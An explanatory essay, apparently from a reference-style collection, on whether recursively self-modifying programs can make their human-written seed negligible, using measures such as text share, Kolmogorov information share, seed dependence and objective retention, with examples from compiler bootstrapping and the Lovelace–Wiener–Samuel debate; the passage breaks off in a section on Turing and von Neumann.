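# Can a computer program itself recursively until the original human-written program is negligible?

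## What the question asks and how to measure what is left of the original program

A computer program is a list of instructions for a machine. Most programs don't change their own instructions while they run. A self-modifying program does, whether or not the changes improve it. Suppose each new version makes the next change, and this continues for a long time. People wrote only the first version, the *seed program*, and the question is whether that seed can shrink until it is negligible.

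The idea of writing a small program and letting the machine do the rest is about as old as artificial intelligence. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that the child's brain would have "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes this line at the start of his 2015 survey of the field, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Turing's scheme needs a teacher, though. If people write a small program and then teach it for years, the program may end up as a tiny part of the result while people still account for nearly all of it. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good described a loop that needs no teacher. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every such activity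 could design better machines than they can.

Whether the original program becomes negligible depends on what one counts. Even after every line that people wrote is gone, the program can still behave as they made it behave. Those lines can also all remain while almost everything of interest in the program comes from elsewhere.

### Source code, compilers and interpreters

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python. A processor runs only machine code, a string of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255) that stand for very small operations, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another instruction. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code and saves the result in a file called a binary. An interpreter is a program that reads source code and carries it out as it goes, without saving a binary.

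A compiled program exists in two forms, source code and binary, and it can change either one. IBM's SSEC computer, demonstrated in January 1948, could already alter its instructions as if they were data. The Linux kernel patches its own machine code in memory when it starts, to suit the processor. Self-modification is easier under an interpreter, because the program can write new source code and have the interpreter run it.

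### Yampolskiy's three levels

None of these examples gets better at changing itself. Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into three levels.

Plain self-modification does not improve a program. Programmers use it to hide what software does, and virus writers use it to make each copy of a virus look different to antivirus software. The program's text changes, but its algorithm stays the same.

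Self-improvement, the next level, makes the program better at its task within a fixed method. The usual example is a genetic algorithm, which holds a set of candidate solutions, scores them with a fitness function, and makes new candidates out of the best. Returns diminish quickly. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler run on its own source code. In his illustrative figures, the first pass makes it 20% faster, the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The gains stop because the faster compiler still applies the same optimisations as the slower one.

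Self-improvement is recursive when each new version is also better at making the next one. A convenient test, from *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. An optimising compiler fails this test because its second pass looks for the same things as its first. Yampolskiy points out in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* that all recursive improvement is improvement, and all improvement is modification.

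According to Yampolskiy, only recursive self-improvement has the potential to completely replace the original algorithm with a different approach, and to do so more than once. This is reasonable for algorithms that keep getting better, but too strong if taken literally, because a program could swap one sorting method for an equally good one, and later swap that for a third, without improving. The claim also does not apply to a program's text, since a virus can rewrite all of its own text at the lowest level.

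In 2015 Yampolskiy called the top level purely theoretical. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same three levels, still finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached it. The journalist Martin Schlak similarly writes in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, a July 2026 report for *Der Spiegel*, that AI can optimise small parts of its own software, such as code that affects how fast a model trains, but that no AI can yet make a complete and improved copy of itself.

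Yampolskiy also noted that the word "self" is awkward here, because if most of the source code changes from one generation to the next, it is hard to say what is improving itself. He suggests reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement" instead, and thinking of a system that builds a *different* system which is better at achieving the same goals. Shared goals then connect the generations, which solves the problem as long as the goals stay the same.

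### The human-written program and everything else people supply

People can contribute a lot to a self-rewriting system without writing any of its code. They collect data, write tests, build the hardware and choose the goals. Whether the human-written program can become negligible is therefore a narrower question than whether human input can, and the two questions can have different answers.

Many current self-rewriting agents have two parts. The *base model* is a trained language model that the agent calls to propose changes. The *scaffold* is the ordinary code around the model, which holds the agent's prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Suppose people write a 1,000-line scaffold, and the agent rewrites it until none of the original lines are left. The human-written program is then gone, but the base model remains, with billions of numbers that a training process fitted largely to human-written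 text. Nobody wrote those numbers by hand, so they are not part of the seed program, but it would be odd to say that people no longer contribute to the agent.

Recursive improvement need not involve changes to code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes three routes: AI systems may produce better code and designs for their successors, produce better data, or divide the work among many specialised systems. A system that improved only through its data could keep its program text intact. The word "self" does not specify where the improvement happens either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) maps 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and argues that terms such as self-refine, self-play and self-evolve hide large differences in ambition. It classifies work by both the kind of improvement and how far the loop is closed.

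People often take part in the improvement process. Yampolskiy distinguishes direct recursive improvement, where the system makes all the modifications, from indirect forms, such as improvement by a team of human scientists and AI programs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise stresses that recursive improvement does not imply one AI rewriting itself, and says that anyone who calls such a process autonomous should specify how much people do and at which point. Some human contributions leave no line in the finished program. For example, Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

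### Text share

The most obvious measure of what remains is *text share*, the fraction of the current code that is still the seed's code. Take a seed of 1,000 lines, and let each round of rewriting replace a random 10% of the lines, wherever they came from. On average nine tenths of the surviving seed lines get through each round, so the expected text share after *n* rounds is

0.9<sup>n</sup>.

The expected share of original lines still in the program is 35% after 10 rounds and 12% after 20. It first drops below 1% at round 44, where 0.9<sup>44</sup> is about 0.0097, or roughly ten of the thousand lines. By round 66, the expected number of surviving lines is less than one.

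Now suppose that people put 5% of the lines out of reach, perhaps the ones that state the goal and check each rewrite, and that each round replaces a random 10% of the rest. The text share becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9<sup>n</sup>,

which is 5.9% after 44 rounds and can never fall below 5%. Whether a recursively improving system needs unchanging segments of this sort is a question that Yampolskiy leaves open. He compares them to stretches of DNA that related species share almost unaltered.

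Both results depend on assumptions that real software may not meet. The 5% floor holds only if the program stays the same size. If it grows to 100,000 lines, the 50 protected lines make up only 0.05% of it, although they may still determine which rewrites survive. The steady decay occurs only if the program picks the lines to rewrite at random. A program that rewrites the same 100 lines in every round will still have 90% of its seed after a thousand rounds.

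The loss of a program's original text is not evidence that the program has become more capable, or vice versa. A program could rename all its variables and reorder the statements whose order makes no difference, bringing the share of original text close to zero in one round while doing exactly what it did before. One new line with a better formula can also make a program much more capable while leaving 99.9% of the text in place.

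### Information share

Renaming variables makes a count of surviving original lines misleading. A more robust measure is *information share*, the fraction of the current program's shortest description that the seed supplies. The length of that shortest description is called Kolmogorov complexity.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text *x*, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a much shorter program. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount that does not depend on *x*.

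Write K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when it may read *y* for free. If S is the seed and P the current program, a natural definition is

information share = (K(P) − K(P | S)) / K(P).

The numerator is the number of bits that having the seed S saves in describing P. If P is S with new variable names generated by a short rule, then K(P | S) is about the length of that rule, so the share stays near 1 even though the text has changed.

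The saving cannot exceed K(S), apart from a small correction, because one can always describe P by first describing S and then using S to describe P. So a seed of 10,000 bits can supply at most about 1% of a program whose shortest description is a million bits long. A program might get that big by reading in data from outside, but there is a mathematical bound on how much information it can add by computation alone.

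K is hard to use in practice because no program can compute it for every text. The length of a compressed file plus the length of the program that decompresses it gives an upper limit on K, but we can usually only estimate the information share or argue that it is low.

### Seed dependence

*Seed dependence* measures the seed's effect on the late program's behavior rather than what the late program contains. It is how differently the late program would behave if the seed had been different and everything else the same. One could estimate it by starting the process from several seeds, with the same data, tests and computing time, and comparing how the final programs behave.

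A ball dropped anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. If self-rewriting similarly leads every seed to the same program, the choice of seed makes no difference, so seed dependence is zero. Information share would still be high if each seed on its own held all the information needed to reach that program.

The measure is meaningful only for a specified range of alternative seeds. Every late program depends on its seed in a trivial sense, because a seed that crashes on its first instruction produces no later programs. It is therefore usually more useful to compare seeds that work. Even then, the result can vary with how different the seeds are. Seeds written by the same team may lead to similar programs when a more varied set would not.

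### Objective retention

The last measure, *objective retention*, is whether late versions of the program are still selected using the objective that people wrote. The *objective* is the function or standard used to score versions. The *evaluator* is the procedure that applies the objective and decides which rewrites to keep, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a benchmark.

The objective can be written in the seed program's own code or in a separate file that the program never changes. If it is in a separate file, the program's share of original text can fall to zero while the objective still fully applies, just as a breeder's standard can stay fixed while the animals change. Yampolskiy thinks one would ideally prove that the improved program has the same goals as the original. He adds that such a proof covers only one version of the source code, so each rewrite needs a new proof, though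 he suspects that redoing a proof for slightly changed code is easier than starting over.

### Two compilers in which the measures come apart

Compilers make good test cases because, for decades, people have used old compilers to build new ones. Programmers usually write a language's compiler in that same language, so they need a working compiler for the language before they can compile the new one. Solving this circular problem is called *bootstrapping*.

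Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gives a small, harmless example from the C compiler before describing the compiler back door for which the lecture is famous. Computers store characters as numbers, so when a C programmer writes the new-line character as `\n`, the compiler has to turn it into the right number. The compiler's source does this with a rule that amounts to "for `\n`, return `\n`". The rule looks circular, and it works only because the existing compiler binary already turns the second `\n` into a number.

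Thompson then adds `\v`, the vertical tab. If he writes "for `\v`, return `\v`", the old compiler rejects the source because it has no number for `\v`. So he looks up the code, which is 11, and writes "for `\v`, return 11". The old compiler accepts this and produces a new binary, which he installs. He can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler built in this line still translates `\v` to 11.

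That one human-written number has a text share of zero in the current source, but seed dependence on this point is total. If Thompson had typed 12 by mistake, every later compiler would have produced 12 for `\v`, and nobody could have found the error by reading that source. The number survives in the binary, which is one reason to say whether one is counting the source or the binary.

The same thing happens in current software. *Whence '\n'?* traces the new-line character through the compiler for Rust, a widely used programming language. Rust's compiler is written in Rust, and its rule for `\n` refers to `\n`. The first Rust compiler was written in another language, OCaml, and its rule referred to OCaml's `\n`. Only the source of the OCaml compiler contains the actual number, 10. Rust's developers replaced their OCaml code long ago, but by Rust 1.81 the value had passed from binary to binary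 through at least 81 versions. The number came from the tool that compiled the seed and was never in the seed's text, so it counts as human input and not as part of the original program.

GNU Guix, a project that distributes a complete operating system built from source, is nearly the opposite case. Such systems traditionally start from ready-made binaries, which for Guix came to about 250 MB, far too much for anyone to inspect. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced that a 357-byte program had replaced them as the starting point for a graph of more than 22,000 software packages.

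The seed, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a file, skips the comments, and writes out the corresponding bytes. It is used to build a slightly more convenient tool of the same type, then several more, then a simple compiler called M2-Planet. M2-Planet builds Mes, which combines an interpreter for the language Scheme with a C compiler. Mes builds a small C compiler called TinyCC, which builds old versions of the standard GNU compiler, and these are used to build the rest of the system. The developers acknowledged that in 2023 a ready-made Scheme interpreter of about 25 MiB, some 73,000 times the size of the seed, still ran the early steps.

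The 357-byte seed is a negligible fraction of the finished system. The choice of seed hardly matters, as long as it works. *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, a section of the Guix manual, gives a short command that makes the same program from its text with two ordinary utilities, and someone who started from that copy would get the same system. But a malicious seed could corrupt everything built from it, and the developers wanted a seed small enough to read in large part to rule this out.

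But people wrote the source code for every stage, so the system did not write itself. The Scheme interpreter in Mes alone is about 5,000 lines of C. None of those lines came from hex0, which only started the chain of translation. The original program is negligible here by text share, and by seed dependence among seeds that work, even though the human contribution is close to total.

### Four views

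On self-rewriting programs proper, where the program also writes the new source, there are four main views.

- Everything traces back to the programmer, because a computer only works out the consequences of the instructions and inputs that it gets, however unfamiliar the later code may look.
- A program can replace every part of itself, including the part that does the replacing, as in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.
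- The code can go while the objective stays, because each version survives only if it does well by a standard that people set.
- The process runs out of resources, because further improvements become too hard to find or too expensive to check before the seed has stopped mattering.

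## The view that nothing comes out that was not put in

People who hold the first of these views can accept that a program may rewrite every line of its own text. They claim that the new lines were already implicit in what people gave it. This claim is mainly about information share, and its modern form has a proof.

### Lovelace, Wiener and Samuel

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. It would have taken its instructions from punched cards. In Note G, reprinted by Classics in the History of Psychology, she warned against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate mathematical truths.

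Lovelace still accepts that a few orders can lead to long and unexpected results. In Note F she considers ten equations from which the engine has to eliminate nine unknowns. By her count, three instruction cards used repeatedly can replace 330, and with enough equations the same three could replace millions. She also suggests making up arbitrary mathematical laws and setting the engine to work on them to get numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she expects little practical use from this.

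The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program developed at IBM. The program rated each possible move by a weighted sum of factors, such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and worked out which weights best fitted its record of won and lost games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people had fixed the list of factors, but the weights and tactics came from the machine's own games, and people who played against it called it original.

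Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known of these checkers programs, replied in *Science* that September. In the abridged text in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions a machine seems to have, on his view, are the programmer's or derive from them by rules the programmer specified. This holds even when a program beats its programmer at checkers, because the programmer wrote the procedure by which it learned. Samuel kept his low opinion of Wiener's 1960 article. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) contrasted it with another of Wiener's papers, which he praised as level-headed.

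Samuel added that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines do. Many readers today would accept something like the second option, which leaves no obvious reason to trace a machine's output back to its programmer and no further. Samuel's own intentions came from his genes, upbringing and teachers, through processes he did not choose, so by the same reasoning he produced nothing that had not been put into him.

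Turing had already answered Lovelace along these lines in the 1950 paper that proposed the child machine. He asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known principles. One could reply that the programmer is the last person in the chain who intended anything. That may be a good reason to hold the programmer responsible for what the program does, but we cannot use it to work out how much of the program came from the programmer.

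### Tracing a result, foreseeing it and controlling it

Turing also wrote that machines often surprised him. He thought that people who deny machines can surprise us wrongly assume that someone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it.

A child can take a whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until the result is 1. This takes 10 steps starting from 26, but 111 steps starting from 27, with numbers as high as 9,232. The rule and the starting number completely determine the path, but nobody can see it in them without doing the arithmetic.

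Wiener was more worried about control. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand the behavior of any machine they build, but a machine can finish its task before they do, just as a driver with working brakes can hit a wall he sees too late. In his example, someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner did not want these bottles, even though they came entirely from an instruction that people gave.

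So Samuel can be right about where a machine's behavior comes from while Wiener is right about control. The gap between origin and control widens when a program rewrites itself. With a full log of the program's inputs, an engineer could in principle replay a thousand rewrites and trace any line of the last version back to the first. But the replay requires as much computation as the original run, and understanding it takes longer than running it.

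### How much a closed program can add to itself

The modern argument makes "what was put in" precise by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a text's shortest description. Take a program P<sub>1</sub> that is closed, meaning that it gets no data from outside, and deterministic, meaning that it makes no random choices. It writes a successor P<sub>2</sub>, which writes P<sub>3</sub>, and so on. To describe P<sub>n</sub>, one does not have to write it out. It is enough to supply P<sub>1</sub> and the number *n*, and to say

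"run P<sub>1</sub> and take its *n*th successor."

Describing P<sub>1</sub> takes K(P<sub>1</sub>) bits and describing *n* takes K(n) bits. The instructions for running the programs and counting them take some fixed number of bits, *c*, whatever P<sub>1</sub> and *n* are. The shortest description of P<sub>n</sub> cannot be longer than this one, so

K(P<sub>n</sub>) ≤ K(P<sub>1</sub>) + K(n) + c.

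Writing *n* in binary takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. The handbook chapter *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990) uses the same fact to explain that a string of *n* ones contains little information because a program of about log *n* bits prints it.

Suppose the seed is a one-megabyte program (8 million bits) that cannot be compressed. After a million rewrites, *n* adds about 20 bits to the bound, and after 10<sup>20</sup> rewrites, about 67. By then the program may be a thousand times larger than the seed and share no lines with it.

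In most closed programs, the seed supplies nearly all the information in later versions. Computing P<sub>n</sub> from the seed, P<sub>1</sub>, requires only *n* and the fixed instructions, so K(P<sub>n</sub> | P<sub>1</sub>) is at most K(n) + c. If that comes to 1,000 bits and the shortest description of P<sub>n</sub> is 8 million bits long, the seed supplies more than 99.98% of the information. The exception is a program that discards nearly everything, leaving something not much longer than the description of *n*.

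### De Blanc's counting argument and Mahoney's model

Matt Mahoney, who works on data compression, listed several arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI) in a 2008 post to SL4, a mailing list about self-improving AI, titled *Is there a model for RSI?* One was the complexity argument that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic (or Kolmogorov) complexity.

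A week later Peter de Blanc showed that this is false as stated. McCabe (2008) quotes his argument in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a reply in the same discussion. De Blanc's example is a machine that outputs a copy of itself with one change: the model number in the copy's memory is one higher. No two machines in this line are the same. There are only 2,047 strings of ten bits or fewer, so at most 2,047 machines can have a complexity of ten bits or less. Only finitely many machines fit under any other limit too, so an endless line of different machines must eventually exceed it. The first machine in the line that is more complex than machine 1 has a parent that is no more complex than machine 1, so that parent produced something more complex than itself.

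The same is true of any endless series of distinct programs, including one that keeps improving. This does not contradict the bound, because K(*n*) also grows without limit, though very slowly. The only information the *n*th machine has that the first lacks is its position in the series.

In principle this is enough to make the seed negligible, even in a closed system. Once the model number takes more bits to describe than the rest of the machine, the seed supplies less than half of the total, but the only information gained is a count of the machine's ancestors. With a seed of 8 million bits, reaching that point takes roughly 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> generations, a number with 2.4 million digits.

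Mahoney posted a formal model that September, which Yampolskiy describes in his 2015 survey. A goal is a function G that scores every possible output. A program has this goal if the score of its output never falls as the program gets more time, and always rises again eventually. Roughly, one program improves on another if both have the goal and the first scores higher in the same time. Each program outputs its successor when it receives the special input −1. The first program, P<sub>1</sub>, is recursively self-improving if the resulting series improves forever.

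Yampolskiy reports Mahoney's main result as a proof that the algorithmic complexity of P<sub>n</sub> is "not greater than O(log n)", meaning that it stays below a fixed multiple of log *n* once *n* is large enough. This is correct for a fixed seed, since K(P<sub>1</sub>) is then a constant and log *n* eventually exceeds any constant. But it is easy to misread because it leaves out K(P<sub>1</sub>), which makes up nearly the whole bound for any feasible number of rewrites. Only the growth in complexity has to stay near log *n*, so an 8-million-bit program does not have to shrink to 20 bits after a million rewrites.

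Yampolskiy concludes that only a very limited gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. This limit applies only to knowledge that does not already follow from the seed.

 Consequences of the seed that would take a million years to work out do not count against the limit.

The limit is also nearly part of Mahoney's definition, since a program that may not take in outside information can be expected to gain hardly any new information. In an exchange preserved in Denis (2008), *A model of RSI*, he explains that self-improvement in his sense uses no outside information that was not available at the start, which excludes machine learning, human education and evolution.

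Denis, another member of the list, objected that there is no firm line between a program and its data. He argued that one can always treat the first program as fixed and the later versions as its data, so self-rewriting is "only an illusion". Mahoney agreed that under his definitions a program that rewrites itself is no different from an ordinary program whose output would improve with more time. This is a fair point about what the machine computes, but it doesn't affect text share, because the seed's lines are gone once the program has overwritten them.

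### Running time and usefulness

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how long a program runs. Suppose a program learns the board game Go by playing against itself, and generates its "random" moves by a fixed rule so that it stays deterministic. The instructions "play one game and stop" and "play 10<sup>20</sup> games and stop" differ by at most about 67 bits, so the two resulting players have nearly the same shortest description. But at a million games a second, the second player takes about three million years to produce. Someone who wants to play against a strong opponent tonight therefore needs a copy of that player, not just the seed.

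Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of self-improving AI, gives a larger example in his essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. A program simulates the evolution of 10<sup>44</sup> organisms, which is one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints out the winner. However intricate the winner looks, its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that of the code that defines the contest. (Yudkowsky says that a closed system can never increase in complexity, which needs the same log *n* correction as Mahoney's claim.)

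Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work out a small case in which computing makes information usable without adding any. Take a list of *n* places with a 1 in one of them and zeros in the rest. The list fully determines where the 1 is. A learner that can afford to look at only *b* places learns, on average,

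log<sub>2</sub> n − ((n − b)/n) × log<sub>2</sub>(n − b) bits

about its position. For a list of 1,024 places, that is 5.5 bits after looking at half of them, and the full 10 bits after looking at them all. The list has not changed in the meantime.

A better program also does not have to be more complex. Suppose a program predicts how long a pendulum takes to swing by looking up the nearest entry in a table of a hundred rough measurements. If it replaces the table with the textbook formula, its predictions improve. Its complexity also falls, because the measurement errors in the table had no shorter description. Yudkowsky points out that a program can also become more complex without improving, by taking in random bits. McCabe adds that a billion PCs are probably not much more complex than one, although they can do far more.

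The bound means that a closed program cannot find out how a coin landed in the next room, and neither can any successor it designs. This is a serious limit for a program meant to learn about the world. It matters much less for one meant to find faster code or longer proofs, because those follow from what the program already has.

### Would the program already have to be that good?

Another argument on Mahoney's list is that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart". Yampolskiy turns this into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program R<sub>1</sub> cannot solve some problem, but then modifies itself into a version that can. The modification could have been a step in solving the problem, so R<sub>1</sub> was able to solve it, which contradicts the assumption.

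Whether this argument works depends on what "able" means. If R<sub>1</sub> counts as able to solve anything that it or its successors will ever solve, given unlimited time, then the conclusion is true by definition, because R<sub>1</sub>'s abilities already include everything its successors do.

There is no contradiction if "able" means able to solve the problem within an hour. R<sub>1</sub> might spend a year writing R<sub>2</sub>, which then solves the problem in an hour and goes on to solve a thousand similar ones at the same speed, something R<sub>1</sub> could not have done. Yudkowsky compares the argument to saying that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

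The same logic would also imply, falsely, that studying could never make a student better at mathematics, because anyone who can learn calculus can already do it. Mahoney's version includes the word "test", and that part is harder to dismiss, because a program that cannot recognise a better successor may not be able to choose one, even if it can write one.

### What outside data does to the seed's share

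Real programs are rarely closed. If D stands for all the data that the program has received, a description of P<sub>n</sub> has to include D as well, and the bound becomes

K(P<sub>n</sub>) ≤ K(P<sub>1</sub>) + K(D) + K(n) + c.

McCabe thought that this made the closed case moot, since the input to any real device is enormously complex anyway.

Take the one-megabyte seed again, and suppose that its successor has learned and kept 10<sup>12</sup> bits from outside that neither the seed nor anything else in the program could have predicted. This is 125 gigabytes. The seed can supply at most

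8,000,000 / (10<sup>12</sup> + 8,000,000) ≈ 0.0008%

of the successor's shortest description. By information share, the original program is negligible, and this would be so even if every line of it were still there.

Mahoney makes the same kind of rough estimate for people, in which about 10<sup>7</sup> bits of genetic information produce a brain that learns about 10<sup>9</sup> bits. The genome would then supply about 1% of the total.

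People can contribute most of a program even when the seed is a small share of it. If nine tenths of those 10<sup>12</sup> bits came from books, websites and code that people wrote, then people supplied about 90% of the description, almost none of it through the seed. If the bits came from telescopes and weather stations, the human share could be tiny too. Whether everything in the program came from people therefore depends on where the data came from, not just on the seed's size.

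Data that the program generates for itself hardly reduces the seed's share of the information. A closed program could generate and store 10<sup>12</sup> bits of practice problems, which would reduce the seed's share of the text almost to zero, but the seed would still determine every one of those problems.

Counting bits is also a poor guide to how much a contribution matters. A person who picks one program out of a million candidates adds at most about 20 bits. A single bit in the seed can determine whether the program maximizes or minimizes a score. With the same 10<sup>12</sup> bits of data, those two seeds would lead to very different programs, so seed dependence can be large even when the seed's share of the information is close to zero.

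### When different seeds learn the same thing

With enough shared data, the starting point may stop mattering. Suppose two programs are given the same coin flips and allow only two possibilities, that the coin is fair or that it lands heads 70% of the time. The first program initially assigns these equal probability, while the second starts with odds of a million to one against the biased coin.

After each toss, a program multiplies its odds in favour of the biased coin by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for heads and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for tails. If the coin is biased, the odds double about every eight or nine tosses on average. The second program reaches even odds after about 170 tosses. After 1,000 tosses, both programs give the biased coin a probability very close to 1, and nobody could tell from their predictions which one started with the lower odds.

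This fails if a program starts out giving the truth a probability of zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. It also fails if the data cannot distinguish between the possibilities. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example with two rules for numbers written in binary. The first rule returns 1 if exactly one of the last two digits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The second returns the third digit from the end. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, both rules give 0, 1 and 1. A program that prefers the first rule and a program that prefers the second will both fit this data perfectly, however often they see it, but they will still disagree about the number 1.

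Programs that choose their own data may never collect the observation that would settle a disagreement between them. Two programs can also come to agree about every fact and still behave differently because they have different goals. Observing coin flips, for example, gives a program no reason to change its goals.

How quickly a program stops taking in outside information also matters. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple model in which the program's new predictions in each round are a weighted average of its old predictions and a fixed outside source. If the outside source always gets a weight of 10%, the influence of the starting point after *n* rounds is 0.9<sup>n</sup>, the same decay as for the seed's original lines under random rewriting.

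The outside weight can also shrink over time. If it goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the influence of the starting point after *t* rounds is 1/(t + 1), which falls to 1% after 99 rounds and continues towards zero. If the weight goes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the influence never falls below one half. In both cases the program ends up relying almost entirely on its own predictions. But as long as no single weight is 100%, the starting point's influence fades away completely only if the weights add up to infinity, as they do in the first case.

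### A theorem on what rewriting can decide

The complexity bound limits how much information a program holds. Lu instead asks which problems a self-revising program can decide, meaning that it gives the correct yes-or-no answer to every case in finite time. The program has access to a resource A, which stands for all the answers it can look up.

The theorem allows the program to make any number of changes to any part of itself, including its solver, tests, interpreter and the part that makes the improvements. If the process always finishes with the right answer, some fixed program with access to A could already decide the problem. If the process also uses an outside resource E, it can decide only what a fixed program with access to both A and E could decide.

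The proof resembles the derivation of the complexity bound. A single fixed machine with access to A simulates the whole process step by step, treating every rewrite as data, and so decides whatever the changing program decides. Therefore, no amount of rewriting will let an ordinary program solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

This limit supports the first view less than it may seem to. For an ordinary computer with no special resource, the limit is the set of all problems that any computer can decide. That set is the same whoever wrote the seed, so the limit does not show that the programmer contributed anything in particular.

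It also sets no upper limit on practical improvement, as Lu stresses. A program could keep extending a table of answers and use a slow method for everything else. The range of questions it answers quickly would grow forever, although the set of problems it can decide would not.

Lu also ran experiments in which programs learned a rule by querying a teacher, and one program revised how it chose its queries. Halfway through, the most common kind of input changed. In the larger version of the task, averaged over the learning that followed, the queries this program had made so far settled 50% of the inputs, compared with 9% for a program that kept its old method. Self-revision helped but did not beat ordinary programming, since a simple standard method reached 53% with much less computation.

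Lu concludes that people are necessary if they are the only source of some information that the task requires, but the theorem does not show that they are the only source. Lu also warns that a program may still depend on what its teacher told it after it stops consulting the teacher, much as the C compiler still depends on the 11 that Thompson typed.

### Learning from one's own output

A language model can write as much training text for its successor as anyone could want, which makes it tempting to think that it could improve by learning from its own output. Zenil and colleagues show that imitation alone does not do this. Let Q be the probabilities that the current model gives to different outputs, and R those of the successor. If the successor trains only to predict samples from Q, its expected loss is

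H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how unpredictable the samples are, and the successor cannot change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q, and it reaches its minimum, zero, only when R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. If a model outputs "heads" 70% of the time, a successor that outputs it 80% of the time predicts the model's output worse, even if the real coin lands heads 80% of the time.

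In practice the successor learns from a limited number of samples, so it will not be an exact copy, but its errors don't tend to be improvements. In the simplest version of the model, each generation adopts the frequencies in a sample of *N* outputs from the last one, and a standard measure of diversity falls by a fraction 1/*N* per generation on average. With 100 samples, about 37% of the diversity is left after 100 generations. Eventually only one output remains, selected by chance. The details of the original distribution are then lost, which shows that a process can erase much of its starting point without improving.

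Zenil and colleagues conclude that improvement needs a standard other than agreement with the model's own output, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a measured running time. The title of their paper claims more broadly that self-improvement and the Singularity are not near without what they call symbolic model synthesis, meaning building and testing explicit programs, equations or other models. Their calculation does not establish this broader claim, because it covers a model that only imitates itself, and Zenil and colleagues write that recent frontier systems, including Fable and Astra, are no longer purely statistical language models.

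Their standard does not require new human data, either. A Go program can generate all of its own games and still improve, because the rules determine who won. This program is closed in the complexity calculation, since the rules are part of the seed and nothing else is added. Zenil and colleagues count it as open, because the program's evaluation of its own play cannot change the result of a game. The rules may take up only a few thousand bits of the seed, but they determine which changes to the program count as improvements.

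## The view that a program can replace every part of itself

Neither the complexity bound nor Lu's theorem rules out a program overwriting every line of its own text. People who think a program can outgrow its original code also claim that it can overwrite the part that does the overwriting, and that the result can be better than the previous version.

### From the child machine to seed AI

Turing expected to try several child machines before finding a good one. In his 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he compared this process to evolution. The child machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

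Turing also saw a puzzle in machines that change their own rules. A machine's rules should cover everything it will ever do, including what it does after learning something, so it seems they can't change. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, with "only an ephemeral validity". His child machine therefore always keeps a fixed core. On a modern computer, though, that core could be just the processor's instruction set, which isn't part of the seed program.

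In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build something as complicated as itself. Factories make things simpler than themselves, but living things have offspring as complex as themselves and, over many generations, more complex descendants. By "complication" he meant what a machine can do, not how many parts it has. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his conclusion that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while a machine above it can build others more complex than itself, in a process that "can become explosive". Von Neumann never defined this size exactly, but he was sure it was related to self-reproduction.

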